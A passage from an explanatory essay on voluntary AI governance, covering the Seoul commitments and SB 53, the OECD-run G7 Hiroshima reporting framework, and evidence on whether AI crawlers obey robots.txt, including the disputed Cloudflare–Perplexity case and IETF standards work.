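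That same month, according to Tucker and colleagues, the American government also used an export-control directive to force Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide. The government lifted the suspension after 18 days. No voluntary scheme could have removed a model so quickly, though Tucker and colleagues cite the case as a warning against leaving such decisions to officials' discretion.

The promises may have had their largest effect on legislation. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish frameworks much like those companies promised in Seoul. Legislators could copy a practice that several companies had already shown to be workable, and those companies had less reason to oppose it. How much the Seoul promises contributed is unclear, since three of the leading companies had published frameworks beforehand.

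### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 took a different approach and asked companies to describe what they do. It agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under a process begun in Hiroshima in 2023. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire based on the code. Companies explain how they identify risks, protect their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers. OECD (2026) says the framework "encourages transparency and accountability".

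About twenty organisations submitted reports in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several large Japanese companies. The OECD does not audit or grade their answers. A company that says it tests for dangerous capabilities may run hundreds of tests or only a few, and readers have only the company's own account to judge by.

The scheme therefore shows how many companies take part, but not how many comply. It could still be useful because, if companies answer the same questions each year, an investor or journalist can notice when an answer changes. An engineer at one company can also learn how another handles incidents. But, as with incident reports, a common form gives companies no reason to disclose anything embarrassing.

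It is also unclear how much the G7 still cares about the framework. Officials updated it in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues found that the G7 leaders did not mention it in their June summit texts. The May update added more data sources, which might eventually let readers check a company's answers against something other than its word.

### Whether crawlers obey robots.txt

Outsiders can test much more directly whether AI developers respect voluntary limits on their crawlers, the programs that visit web pages and copy their text. In 1994, the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed a way for site owners to ask crawlers to stay out. The owner puts a text file called robots.txt at a standard address, listing crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should avoid. A newspaper can use it to allow Google's search crawler and ask OpenAI's to stay out entirely.

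A well-behaved crawler reads a site's robots.txt file before anything else, but any crawler can skip it. The IETF made the format a proposed standard in 2022 and warned that its rules are "not a form of access authorization", meaning that they state what the site's owner wants but don't block access.

Robots.txt, the file websites use to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages, worked fairly well for search engines because sites wanted visitors and search engines wanted continued access. A developer that trains a model on a newspaper's articles sends the newspaper few readers in return, so the newspaper has less reason to cooperate and the developer has more to lose by staying away. A developer that complies also gives up text that a less scrupulous rival may keep.

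Many sites have responded by asking crawlers to stay away. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a large collection of web text used to train models. Within a year, restrictions in robots.txt had grown to cover at least 5 per cent of the whole collection and at least 28 per cent of its most important sources. These figures do not measure how many crawlers complied with the requests.

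In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt instructions on their university's websites and tracked 130 self-identified crawlers for 40 days. The crawlers followed the instructions less often as they became stricter, and those that fetch pages for AI search tools rarely checked the file. These results come from a single university, and crawlers that identify themselves probably follow instructions more often than those that hide their identity.

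TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge crawlers, reported that the share of AI crawlers' requests that ignored robots.txt rose from about 3 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits when publishers are alarmed, but even its figures imply that most requests still complied.

The dispute is partly about what the file covers. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for millions of sites, set up new sites, used the file to tell all crawlers to stay away, and then asked the AI search company Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity's answers described their contents. Cloudflare accused it of using a crawler disguised as an ordinary browser. ChatGPT, by contrast, stopped when it read the file. Perplexity disputed the accusation, arguing that fetching a page because a user has asked about it is not crawling. It is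 not obvious why a person may open a page in a browser but the person's software may not, though the publisher loses the visit whether or not the fetch counts as crawling.

The IETF is working on a more precise signal that would let sites state how others may use their pages, for instance by allowing search but not AI training. It formed a group for this in early 2025. Mark Nottingham, who wrote that there are no standards police, co-chairs the group. The group aimed to finish by August 2025 but missed that date. Its members disagreed about the categories of use, including whether an AI-written answer at the top of a results page should count as search.

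A better vocabulary would help a developer that wants to comply but can't tell what a site objects to, though it wouldn't stop one that understands the objection and wants the text anyway. The group is solving the coordination problem, but not the conflict between sites and developers over who bears the loss.

Governments and companies have begun to press AI developers to follow robots.txt. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to do so. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a convenient way to show that they are meeting their legal duties on copyright, so robots.txt has acquired some legal weight in Europe. In the same month, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers on new customers' sites unless the owner allowed them.

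Blocking works without the consent of the crawler's operator, but it also affects other visitors. Site owners who cannot distinguish a disguised crawler from a reader may make everyone log in or pay. Archives and university researchers who always obeyed robots.txt can then lose access to pages that used to be open.
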